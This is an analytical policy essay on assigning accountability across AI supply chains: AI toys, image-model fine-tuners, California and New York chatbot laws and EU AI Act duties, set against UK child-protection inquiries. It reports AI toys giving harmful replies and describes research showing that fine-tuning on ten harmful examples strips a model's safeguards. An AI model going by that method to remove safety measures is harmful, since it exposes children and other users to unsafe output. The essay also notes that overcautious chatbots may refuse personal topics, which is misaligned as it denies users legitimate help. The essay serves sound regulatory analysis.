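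Sometimes the company at the start of the supply chain could not be identified. When a BBC reporter asked a £75 plush toy, sold as My Baby Bunny, to define the word "sexual", it responded as though she had threatened to kill herself. The BBC asked the website that sold the toy, people in the industry and several companies it thought might be the maker, but never found out who made it. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) points out that this left nobody to ask for an explanation.

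California's legislators temporarily banned such toys instead of choosing which company should answer for them. SB 867 became law on 10 September 2026 and, until 1 January 2031, forbids anyone to make, sell, offer to shops or hold for sale a toy containing a companion chatbot, according to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026). A companion chatbot is an AI chat system that gives humanlike, adaptive responses and can sustain a relationship over repeated conversations.

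The case for the bill drew on the toy tests and the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, according to papers from the California State Assembly. The bill's author presented the ban as a four-year pause to write safety standards, according to the California State Senate, and the Assembly passed the bill 74 to 1. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the California Retailers Association and the Civil Justice Association of California as opponents. New York followed in November with a five-year ban and penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, according to *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026).

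A ban has a practical advantage over naming an owner because a regulator can enforce it by finding the shop, without knowing which model is inside a toy or who made it. The shops are also few and large. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reported that by early December Amazon had removed many of the toys and was requiring brands to get approval first. eBay banned children's toys with companion chatbots worldwide, according to SEIKOURI's *Your Kid's AI Friend Was Delisted, Not Recalled*.

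But shops can miss things. Amazon took down one toy bunny, then had to remove it again when it came back 48 hours later under a different seller, according to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026).

The ban takes the market away from careful toy makers as well as careless ones. Curio's toy Grem, for example, referred the BBC to an adult when asked about running away from home. It is uncertain how much children lose by this, because Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) judged 27 per cent of the outputs from Grem and two other toys inappropriate for children, regardless of guardrails. The ban also does nothing about toys that children already have, and SEIKOURI notes that neither Amazon nor eBay has said what should happen to the ones they sold. Unless legislators extend the ban, they will still have to decide in 2031 what each company in the supply chain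 must do.

### Image models and the people who adapt them

Nobody has identified a fine-tuner in Kumma's chain, but the fine-tuner is the central figure in the trade in fake images of real people. The process starts with models that anyone can download, such as Stable Diffusion and Flux, which turn written descriptions into pictures. Low-rank adaptation lets a user teach such a model a particular face by training a small add-on rather than retraining the whole model. According to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, this can take as few as 20 images and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

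The Oxford researchers examined the metadata of thousands of models on two hosting sites, Civitai and Hugging Face. They identified almost 35,000 downloadable variants made to depict identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Ninety-six per cent targeted women, and many carried signs that their makers intended them for creating sexual images without consent. The figure counts models, so it doesn't show how many images people made or how many women those images harmed.

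A person who trains a model on a woman's photographs to fake sexual pictures of her is plainly to blame, as Kouao and Manning were in Victoria Climbié's case, and the companies are in the position of the agencies. The original developer can do little once it has published a model, but the hosting site can read a variant's description and delete the variant. Both sites' terms already prohibited these models, and the Oxford researchers found them by reading information the sites made public.

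This therefore resembles what happened in Surrey in March 2023, when a school referred Sara Sharif to an agency with both the power and the duty to act. The hosts had the information and their own rules, and could have enforced those rules without anyone else's help, so calling this a problem of many hands would understate their responsibility.

Enforcement by one host has limits, however. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned AI models made to depict real people. Emanuel Maiberg reported for the technology news site 404 Media that by July users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Grok's case is different because its owner also runs the social network X, so there is no separate company to blame.

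### Why engineers look elsewhere in the chain

For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects about responsible AI guidelines, under which engineers are supposed to consider how their systems might do harm. The engineers often thought this was outside their power, ability or responsibility, and many assumed it was the job of whoever came before or after them in the chain.

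Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. The practice is very productive, but it also means that an engineer who writes a general-purpose component can do the job well by professional standards without ever learning that it ended up in a teddy bear.

The Southport witnesses who each named a different lead agency were describing an arrangement that had failed, while the engineers were describing one that was working as intended. If that is right, telling engineers to take more responsibility will achieve little without also changing what they can see and what their employers reward. Twenty-seven interviews cannot establish how common the attitude is, and what engineers say about their duties is only indirect evidence of what they do. But the attitude would help explain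 why AI companies write terms of use instead of checking on their customers.

### Where companies differ from agencies

The agencies in the inquiries failed to stop harm done by other people, such as the beating of Victoria Climbié, whereas the companies in an AI supply chain make and sell the product that does the harm. English law generally holds someone who creates a danger to a higher standard than someone who fails to prevent it, and the Supreme Court relied on that distinction in the Poole case. Applying the lessons from councils may therefore hold companies to too low a standard. A shortage of staff partly excuses a council, which has to deal with every child at risk in its area whatever its budget, but it is a weaker excuse for a company like FoloToy, which could have chosen not to sell its talking bear.

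Parliament also gave the safeguarding partners a shared purpose, whereas companies in a supply chain are linked by contract and their interests can conflict. OpenAI supplied FoloToy and also announced a partnership with Mattel, a much larger toy company. A small manufacturer in FoloToy's position has little reason to send its supplier its worst test results, particularly if the supplier is likely to suspend it in response.

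Companies also withhold the facts an investigator would need first. Murray and colleagues had to read Curio's privacy policy to learn which AI companies might be involved, and neither the packaging nor the product page of another toy, Miko 3, named a model. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* describes a letter asking such companies to disclose their product design, data practices and safety testing. The signatories lacked the power that the chair of a statutory public inquiry has to demand such documents.

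This contrast is easy to exaggerate. Agencies in Southport had a common purpose and shared duties, yet they withheld information from one another and none of them took on AR's case. Companies without a common purpose will probably leave gaps at least as wide, but a law giving them one would not necessarily close the gaps.

A more basic difference is that child protection work centres on a named child. Professionals can meet to discuss her, read her history and visit her home. A model developer has thousands of customers and perhaps millions of users it cannot identify, and it has to work out which products and kinds of conversation are dangerous. A joint chronology, a tool the inquiries favoured, has no obvious subject when the danger lies in a product. It would fit better when one user's conversations cause concern, as they did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

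The companies in an AI supply chain can also change. The Children Act's safeguarding partners are the same three bodies from year to year and are easy to find, whereas a toy seller can reappear under another name within two days and a manufacturer can be impossible to trace. Any rule that divides duties among the companies in a chain must first require them to identify themselves.

### What testing can add

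In other ways AI products are much easier to learn from than families. PIRG could ask Kumma the same questions in December that it had asked before the suspension, but no inquiry can repeat Surrey's telephone call to Urfan Sharif with a more sceptical social worker. Where a company has kept its logs, an investigator can read a product's exact words, while Laming had to piece together what a hospital consultant had meant and what other people had understood. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also withdraw it from every product at once, whereas a council cannot end a bad habit among all its staff at once.

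Testing also avoids the inquiries' reliance on cases that ended badly. Common Sense Media's 27 per cent is the failure rate among the answers it tested, and its researchers could measure it without waiting for anyone to be injured. With enough products, researchers could compare toys from companies that control the whole chain with toys whose makers buy in their models, and learn whether dividing the work makes dangerous answers more common. The toy testers did not set out to answer that question, and seven toys would be too few.

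These advantages depend on choices companies make. A company may delete its logs. It may also replace the model without telling anyone, so that the product being tested is no longer the one that frightened a child. A toy's answers also vary between attempts, so passing a retest of a few questions cannot prove that it is safe. Nobody can recall the image models that people have already downloaded from Civitai.

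### Medicines as a rival comparison

Drug safety may be a better guide to some of this. Valproate is an effective epilepsy drug that can cause birth defects and developmental disorders in children whose mothers take it during pregnancy. The manufacturer, the regulator, doctors and pharmacists all had some part in warning women, yet for decades many women took the drug without understanding the risk. *First Do No Harm* (2020), Baroness Cumberlege's review of valproate and two other treatments, called the healthcare system "disjointed, siloed, unresponsive and defensive". That description could also apply to the services in Laming's inquiry into Victoria Climbié's death. But valproate is a commercial product with a very large number of users whom its maker never meets, and in those respects it is closer to Kumma than any family is.

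The comparison also leads to a different remedy. A company needs a licence before it can sell a medicine, and the coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay wanted something similar for AI toys. Its letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny, argued that companies should show the toys are safe before selling them, so that shops don't have to withdraw them "one at a time after harm is found". Licensing suits a drug partly because every tablet contains the same compound over time, whereas Kumma's owners could change the model behind the bear from a web page.

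## The case for one accountable owner

The holder of a medicine's licence must collect reports of side effects for as long as the drug is on sale, whoever makes the tablets, and British law requires the holder to keep a qualified person in charge of that work. Kumma had no equivalent of a licence holder. OpenAI set usage policies and FoloToy made the toy, but neither had to answer for the finished bear and everything inside it. People who favour a single accountable owner want every AI product to have one named body or person, similar to a licence holder, who must make sure that someone deals with each risk, even when other companies do the work.

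### Laming's line and Fulford's gap

Several senior officials told the Climbié inquiry, in effect, that they could not answer for what they had not known, a defence Laming summed up as "no one ever told me". A Haringey councillor testified that whenever she asked questions, the director of social services replied that everything was okay and that she would hear if there was a problem. The council's former chief executive mentioned resources but could not think of anything else he might have done to prevent the death. Laming wanted "a clear line of accountability, from top to bottom", so that everyone would know who was responsible at each level, and called this the most important change to make.

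He meant more by accountability than taking the blame. Community Care's *A valuable legacy*, written by a member of the inquiry team, argues that senior managers must be able to explain why a service failed a child. They can do that only if they know what happened, so the reporting lines beneath them must work, and must catch mistakes before a disaster. The article suggests that managers spend an hour a day in their staff's offices, looking over people's shoulders. Neil Garnham, counsel to the inquiry, gave directors the same advice in a lecture, according to Community Care's *Directors urged to visit the front line*.

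Laming proposed that the heads of the local services sit on a board and appoint one director, who would be responsible for how well the separate agencies, including charities and private firms, worked together. He considered a national child protection agency but rejected it, partly because a child's need for protection is hard to separate from the family's need for support. Police officers, doctors and social workers also have distinct jobs, and he feared that a merged team would blur them. He did not believe that a new agency would find new talent either, since the same staff would probably transfer into it.

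In Southport the problem lay between the agencies. Each had managers and reporting lines, but these are little help when everyone in an agency believes that another agency is dealing with the boy. The Southport Inquiry found that warnings about AR lacked a "destination", because no individual or agency was responsible for getting the risk to the public assessed quickly and dealt with. Fulford wanted a single agency or structure to direct the work, coordinate information sharing and hold the other agencies to account, most likely through one identified person. He left its form open, so ministers could appoint an existing agency as the lead, adapt the scheme for managing dangerous offenders, or create something new.

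In July 2026, the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026) agreed that no organisation had been ultimately accountable for the risk. The government set up a taskforce to examine how agencies decide who owns a risk, particularly when a case passes from one to another. It left the choice of owner to the inquiry's second phase, which formally began on 8 July, according to Landmark Chambers' *Phase 2 of the Southport Inquiry Begins* (2026), and should report in spring 2027. Some smaller changes came sooner. Police can no longer close a repeat referral to Prevent without a senior officer's approval, and reforms now reaching every council give each family that needs help one lead practitioner from the first contact.

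The two inquiries therefore support slightly different kinds of ownership. Laming was mainly concerned with the line of accountability from a front-line worker up to a minister, a problem that naming a responsible executive inside an AI company would address. Fulford's main concern was the gap between organisations that each already had such a line. Choosing one company to answer for the whole product would address that gap.

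### What an owner would change

Suppose the law made the deployer of the homework app its accountable owner. The developer's testers, who had noticed that the model misses hints of distress in long conversations, would know where to send that finding, and an investigator could later ask whether they had sent it. The app store could send the two odd reviews there too. One person would then see all of these items, even though each would still look routine on its own.

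The deployer could ask the fine-tuner to retrain the model, but it would still be responsible and would have to check that the retraining had happened and had worked. In *Southport Inquiry (Vol 1)* (2026), the Youth Justice Legal Centre turned this idea into a routine for people who work with young offenders. It says they should record, at the start of a court order, who the lead professional is, what information the agencies will share, how that person will hear back after making a referral, and how to call a meeting about the risk to others. They should also treat the end of supervision as a predictable point of danger and plan the handover. A software company could adopt most of this routine and plan for its own predictable points of danger, such as the day its supplier replaces the model.

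An accountable owner would also have a reason to ask what other people know. At present, a deployer that logs every conversation may prefer not to read the logs, because a company that read about a child's distress and did nothing looks worse than one that never looked. Ownership removes that advantage only if the law holds the owner responsible for what it should have found out, as well as for what it knew. This incentive to look is probably the best argument for having one accountable owner, because the twelve-year-old's conversations were available all along and the company had no reason to read them.

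### The model developer or the company on the box

The argument for making the model developer the owner starts from its reach. Fixing one model can improve thousands of products, and the developer usually has the best safety researchers in the chain. If it supplies the model from its own servers, it can also cut off a customer that refuses to act responsibly. R.J. Cross of PIRG has pressed developers to check who is building toys on their models. A 2023 policy brief from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, argued that the makers of general-purpose models should not be able to escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

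But the developer does not see the product as a family does. It may see the text of a conversation without knowing that the speaker is six years old, that the voice comes from a teddy bear, or that the packaging promises a friend. It cannot see how people use downloaded copies of its model. It would also be accountable for thousands of products, and might come to describe its role as "strategic", as the Brent chief executive did.

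The company whose name is on the product chose the model, wrote the instructions, and decided to offer the product to children. It can stop selling the product tomorrow, and parents know to complain to it. Consumer law has long taken a similar approach. Under Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, a shop that puts its own brand on a toy can be treated as the toy's producer. The two senators also focused on this part of the supply chain when they asked a regulator to investigate toy companies.

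This company cannot see inside the model. It did not choose the training data, may never receive the developer's test results, and may learn that the model has changed only when its answers change. The company may also be a three-person firm or, like the seller of My Baby Bunny, impossible to trace. So the rule would work best where the company is large and expects to stay in business.

### The platform or a named executive

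Platforms are few, rich and easy to find. That is why campaigners against AI toys wrote to Amazon and eBay, and why Utah passed a law in 2025 that makes app stores verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a child downloads an app. Meta has argued publicly for laws of this kind, which would benefit it by moving the job of checking ages from its apps to the stores that Apple and Google run. Meta's interest doesn't make the argument wrong, since a parent can give a child's age once to a store more easily than to forty apps.

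An app store can refuse or remove an app, but it cannot change how the model answers or see the conversations. With the homework app, the store would have had only two vague reviews to act on. A store could sensibly be accountable for checking whether an app's maker is identifiable and whether the user is a child. It does not know enough to be accountable for the risk that a tutor overlooks a frightened boy.

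The remaining candidate for accountable owner is a person, and Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with the banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, shows what that involves. After the 2008 crash, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions, much as Laming's witnesses had. Under the regime, a regulator must approve each senior manager, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. Larger firms also keep a map of these responsibilities to reveal any gaps. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager in charge of that area, but it must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps for someone in that job. Ministers dropped an earlier plan that would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably.

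Lawmakers have begun to ask something similar of AI companies. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 required the largest developers to designate senior staff responsible for complying with the developers' own safety protocols. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published the following month, asks developers of the most capable models to make suitable senior people responsible for managing the gravest risks, and to ensure they have the staff, money, information and computing power to do so. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is narrower: it lets the regulator, Ofcom, require an online service to name a senior manager, who can be criminally liable for failing to take reasonable steps to stop the company withholding information.

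A named executive at the homework app's deployer could delay a launch, take the app off sale or hire someone to read the logs. But she would have no more insight into the model than her company does, and no authority over the developer. Naming her would establish who inside the deployer must act, but not whether the deployer is the right company to hold accountable. Legislators could decide both questions, and a Senior Managers Regime for AI would fit any of the three companies equally well.

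### California chooses the operator

California has already chosen an accountable owner for companion chatbots. SB 243, approved in October 2025, places its duties on the platform's "operator". The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of the law, defines the operator as whoever makes such a platform available to a user in the state. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims points out that this covers more than chatbot developers. OpenAI may be both developer and operator when it offers ChatGPT directly to the public, but when it supplies a model to a firm that sells a companion chatbot, the operator is most naturally that firm.

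The operator may not let its chatbot talk to anyone unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the operator has to publish the details. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, three more duties apply:

- It must tell the user that he or she is talking to an AI.
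- At least every three hours of continued conversation, it must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.
- It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and how many times they referred users to a crisis service.

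The owner therefore answers to someone outside the company. This matters more here than in child protection, since a business may profit from the long conversations that cause concern. But the annual report is a weak check, because the law limits it to a list of items that does not include the number of missed cases. If the report shows many referrals, the Office of Suicide Prevention would have trouble telling whether the operator is vigilant or many of its users are very unhappy.

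The law's coverage is also uncertain. A companion chatbot must be capable of meeting a user's social needs, and the law excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* predicts continuing doubt about general-purpose products. The homework app, for example, is patient, friendly and available every evening. A lonely boy might well treat it as a companion, but its maker would describe it as a tutor. If a court agreed with the maker, the app would have no accountable owner under SB 243.

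The duties to minors also have the weakness described earlier, because they depend on what the operator knows. Another California statute partly fixes this. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) explains that an app's developer must ask the operating system or app store for a signal of the user's age range. Once the developer receives the signal, the law deems it to know the age range, even if the developer deliberately ignores the signal. The platform supplies information that the owner lacks, and the owner can no longer claim not to know it.

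Later bills have kept the operator as the owner, and the debate has been about how much to demand of it. SB 300 would replace the operator's duty to take "reasonable measures" against sexual content with a duty to prevent it. TechNet and other industry groups objected that this would fundamentally change the legal standard before anyone had seen how the original law worked. An earlier bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Child-safety advocates preferred it to SB 243 (CalMatters, 2025), but the governor vetoed it, fearing it would amount to a ban on minors' use. SB 1119, a further bill to amend SB 243, passed the state Assembly on 31 August 2026 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2026). In September the governor signed a set of child-safety laws that includes limits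 on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

The dispute over SB 300 resembles the one over the burden of proof for bankers. An owner required to take reasonable steps can defend itself after a bad outcome by showing that it took them, which gives it a reason to take them and keep records. It loses that defence if it must prevent the outcome, and it may then decide that the safest product is one that refuses to discuss anything personal.

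### Caution and shared mistakes

Ian Sinclair and John Corden raised that fear of overcaution in their critique of Laming, which the Joseph Rowntree Foundation published. They accepted that the practice in Victoria's case was poor, but argued that agencies have to take some risks and accept some optimistic readings, or the demands on them become unmanageable. They compared avoiding all such risks to detaining everyone with flu-like symptoms in case they have SARS. A manager who alone will answer for the next death has a strong reason to order an investigation of each doubtful family. The owner of a chatbot could likewise have it send a crisis message whenever a child uses the word "sad", until children learn to ignore the message.

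Sinclair and Corden also noted how many professionals had read Victoria's situation in the same way. The French authorities, the social services departments and most of the key hospital staff saw a family with housing problems and a difficult relationship between mother and daughter. An owner who gathered all their opinions might have become more confident in the mistake. Having one owner helps much more when people hold different pieces of information than when they share the same mistaken view. For AI, this is a reason to let outsiders such as PIRG test products too, since a product's owner is likely to think well of it.

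People may also mistake the accountable owner for the cause of the harm. The Southport Inquiry's *Approach to the Phase 2 Terms of Reference* (2026) cautions that the kind of violence it is examining does not typically come from a single cause, agency or failure. Supporters of a single owner can accept this, because their claim is about who must act on a warning. The owner need not have created the danger or carry all the blame afterwards.

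### Authority, information and money

The main objection is that an owner without authority over the others only takes the blame. The Acorns School was close to that position, because it raised the alarm about AR but could not make another agency assess him. If someone had named the school lead agency without giving it more power, it would still have had to ask for an assessment, and it would have taken the blame after the attack.

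The government's response to Southport shows how common the difficulty is. The Home Office is the single point of coordination for the recommendations addressed to central government, but 27 of the 67 recommendations are for other organisations, and the police are operationally independent of the Home Office. The Department of Health and Social Care has limited powers to direct NHS foundation trusts, so the health secretary wrote to two trusts to encourage them to carry out the recommendations addressed to them. Work on at least one of those recommendations has begun, and encouragement may be enough, but not if a trust disagrees.

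Supporters reply that an accountable owner must also have authority, rights to information and money, and both inquiry chairs made similar points. Laming wanted agencies to share budgets and train their staff together. The Southport Inquiry suggested that the duty to assess a dangerous young person might need a basis in statute. Fulford also warned against simply giving that job to the forensic child mental health service, which one witness regarded as the natural choice, because nobody had funded or commissioned the service for it. The government is spending £2.4 billion on its wider reforms of children's social care, and a new legal duty to share safeguarding information was due to begin in September 2026.

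For an AI product, the equivalent would be a right to see the developer's relevant test results, notice before the model changes, and the power to keep the old version until the owner has tested the new one. SB 243 gives the operator none of these. A large toy company might negotiate them, but a small deployer has to accept the developer's terms, and being named the owner will not give it the money for a safety team. Making the developer the owner would solve the problem of power, but the developer would then be accountable for children it cannot see. Among public agencies, Parliament can bring authority and knowledge together by passing a law and providing a budget. In an AI supply chain, separate businesses hold them, and the one that knows more about the child often has less power.

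A legislature could still require the stronger company to help the owner, but every right it gives the owner creates a duty for another company. If the deployer may demand test results, the developer has to run the tests and hand them over. An app store that must pass on a user's age range has to find it out first. These companies would then have duties of their own, and supporters of a single owner would have conceded much of the argument for dividing duties according to what each company controls.

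## The case for dividing duties by control

If the owner of a homework app needs the developer's test results and the app store's age signal, the law has to give the developer and the store duties too. It may be simpler to give each company the duties it can perform than to expect one of them to answer for everything. The EU wrote much of its AI Act on this principle. English child protection also divides duties among several bodies, so there is some experience of what happens when none of them deals with a risk.

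### How far each company can see

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) say in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that usually no single company controls an AI supply chain. Even a home thermostat may rely on data from a national weather service, which relies on thermometers that other people own. The participants depend on one another, but some may not know that the others exist.

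Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see along its supply chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. This seriously hampers risk assessment, which requires knowing both how a model was made and how people use it. A developer cannot anticipate every product its customers will build, and those customers cannot inspect how the model was trained, so in many cases nobody knows enough about both.

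A single accountable owner would also see only part of the supply chain. A review of the paper in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, concludes that rules aimed at one participant will probably be inadequate and unfair unless they account for how the participants depend on each other. It also warns against simply regulating the largest companies, because they can afford compliance costs that would keep smaller rivals out.

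Cobbe and colleagues do not think that everyone in a chain is equally responsible. Some firms supply only supporting services, while a few very large ones are part of many chains. They also accept that it may sometimes be right to hold one organisation accountable. Kumma is probably such a case, since FoloToy chose the models, built the bear and could have found the fault by talking to it for an hour.

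Cobbe and colleagues' most practical criticism concerned a draft of the AI Act. Under the draft, a customer that used an AI system for a purpose its maker had not intended could become responsible for meeting the Act's rules on training and testing. The customer would have had no access to either, and the company that did the training would have had no obligations. They predicted that some customers would pretend to comply, which would be easy because the draft relied heavily on companies assessing themselves.

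Ian Brown (2023) makes a similar point about British firms in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI. He argues that small businesses that sell to the public may lack the power, access or skill to deal with every risk. He proposes four principles for assigning duties: transparency, incentivisation, efficacy and accountability. In practice, he wants developers to tell their customers how they made a system, and customers who find a fault to have a way to report it to whichever supplier is best placed to fix it.

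### What counts as control

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), an article in the law journal SCRIPTed, gives control as one of four grounds for assigning duties. The more a company determines how an AI system works, the more it should do to prevent harm. The other grounds are foreseeability, benefit and capability, meaning who could have foreseen the harm, who profits and who has the means to act.

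These grounds often point to the same company, but not always. The three-person firm that launches a homework app controls the launch but may have no money for safety work. The app store has plenty of money and takes a share of the sales, but has no control over what the app's tutor tells a child. A rule based only on control would put most of the burden on the small firm.

A developer also gives up control when it publishes a model for anyone to download. It can no longer supervise what people do with the model, and the AI Act relaxes some of its duties. Teichmann defends this on the grounds that responsibility should follow control, since holding a developer to duties it cannot perform is impractical. The objection is that the developer chose to publish, knowing it could never recall the copies. The Act partly addresses this by not relaxing those duties for models with "systemic risk",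 its term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models.

Cobbe and colleagues point out that companies selling AI services often describe themselves in contracts as data "processors", the subordinate role in EU data protection law, even when they use customers' data for their own purposes. The EU's Court of Justice has consistently given more weight to the facts than to such labels. A control-based rule for AI would need to do the same, or the company that drafts the contract could choose its own duties.

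### What model developers must disclose

The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, answered part of the criticism of the draft by giving model developers duties of their own. Under Article 53, which has applied since August 2025, the developer of a general-purpose model must:

- keep a technical file on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to regulators on request
- give up-to-date information to companies that intend to build the model into their products
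- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents.

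In the homework example, the testers' finding about missed hints of distress belongs in the regulators' file, but the app's maker is less certain to receive it. Annex XII to the Act specifies what customers must get, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical details and some information about the training data, but it does not mention test results. The information must also give customers a good understanding of the model's limitations, so a regulator could argue that it must include a known weakness. The developer could reply that a general warning is enough.

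A general warning may not achieve much. OpenAI had publicly acknowledged that its safeguards weaken in long conversations before PIRG found the same weakness in Kumma.

### When a customer becomes the provider

Further down the chain, most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI used for sensitive purposes in eight areas, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, arrange human oversight and show that it is accurate.

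Article 25 transfers these duties when someone else takes over the role of provider. A distributor, importer, user organisation or other third party becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

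A firm can change an AI system's purpose without doing any technical work. Daniel Schnurr gives an example in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. A firm that licenses a general chatbot and uses it to build a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is unclear whether the same applies if the firm's personnel staff only ask the chatbot to summarise CVs, or if a university's teachers use it to write sample solutions and then grade students' work against them by hand.

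The homework app is probably not high-risk while its maker sells it to families as a tutor. A school that began grading pupils with it could become the provider of a high-risk system. This is appealing because the school chose the riskier use. But the school also knows less about the model than any of the companies that supplied it, which was Cobbe and colleagues' objection to the draft.

In 2026 the EU tried to fix this with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) now requires the original provider to help whoever replaces it by supplying documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing. Separately, the provider of a high-risk system must sign a written agreement with its suppliers, including those that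 provide AI models, about the information and help the provider needs. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) had reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to general-purpose model developers and make breaches punishable.

The original provider owes its successor no help, however, if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE observes that the duty to sign supplier agreements has no matching exception, so such a provider might still have to cooperate as a supplier. Until a court or regulator settles this, a developer has good reason to add a sentence banning such use to its terms of use. OpenAI's ban on users under 13 showed that a sentence of that kind does little by itself. Brown gives an example from another industry, in which Brazilian police found that illegally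 mined gold may have ended up in phones and games consoles even though technology companies had codes of conduct for their suppliers.

The developer may not know that a successor exists. According to CERRE, the Act does not appear to require someone who modifies a system to tell the original provider. A company with thousands of customers cannot easily find out for itself. Brown's route for reporting faults up the chain is therefore still largely missing.

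The high-risk rules, including Article 25, do not apply yet. They were due to take effect mostly in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Council of the European Union text cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm briefing, advises companies to treat the new dates as firm, because the legislators rejected a proposal to tie the start date to the readiness of the standards. In the meantime, model developers must document their models, but the companies that put those models to high-risk uses do not yet have the duties that the documents are supposed to help them meet. An injured person has to rely on other law, such as product liability.

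### One third of the original training

Fine-tuners, who train an existing model further, may produce what is really a new model, but the AI Act does not specify when they become its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

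Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, which puts the one-third threshold at 10^25. If the education firm in the homework example fine-tunes the model with 10^21 operations, it falls short of the threshold by a factor of 10,000, even if the fine-tuning removes every safeguard the developer built in.

If the firm doesn't know how much computing the developer used and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The fine-tune is still more than 3,000 times too small to reach it. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is a third of 10^23.

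To cross the line, a fine-tuner would have to train on about a third as much data as the developer did, because training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training data, and fine-tuning usually leaves the size unchanged. Few companies could gather that much text, let alone that many examples of good tutoring.

The European Commission gives several reasons for the test:

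- A modification on this scale probably changes the model enough that regulators and customers need new documentation.
- It probably uses a lot of new data, which makes the duties on copyright and training content relevant.
- If the original model had systemic risk, its developer could not reasonably have foreseen how so large a modification would change that risk.

The Commission also wanted a test that companies could easily apply. It made the threshold relative so that it would treat small and large models alike, since the same change takes more computing on a larger model. It limited the burden on anyone who crosses the threshold to documenting the modification and the data used for it.

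The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and that few modifications may currently meet the test. It calls the test forward-looking and may revise it. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, object that modifications that use little compute can also change a model's risks substantially. They are compliance professionals who advise or run businesses that use AI, and they add that such businesses may struggle to estimate the compute used to train the original model. They cite Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who would treat both fine-tuning and altering a model's parameters to disable its safeguards as substantial modifications.

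Experiments support the critics. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less severely. The education firm could therefore make its tutor less safe without intending to, while staying far below the Commission's threshold.

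A defender of the test can reply that it still concerns the model's risks, and that a regulator could find a small modification significant. But the risk at issue is systemic risk, and a tutor that overlooks one frightened boy is a different kind of problem. It would also be hard to argue that the fine-tuner had changed the model's generality.

This leaves the app's maker with documents that describe the developer's original model, because the fine-tuner has no duty under Article 53 to describe what it changed. The table compares the duties that would follow from each company's control with what the AI Act currently requires for this app.

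| Company | Duties that would follow from its control | What the AI Act currently requires |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Test long conversations; warn customers about the failures it finds | Documentation for regulators and customers, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content |
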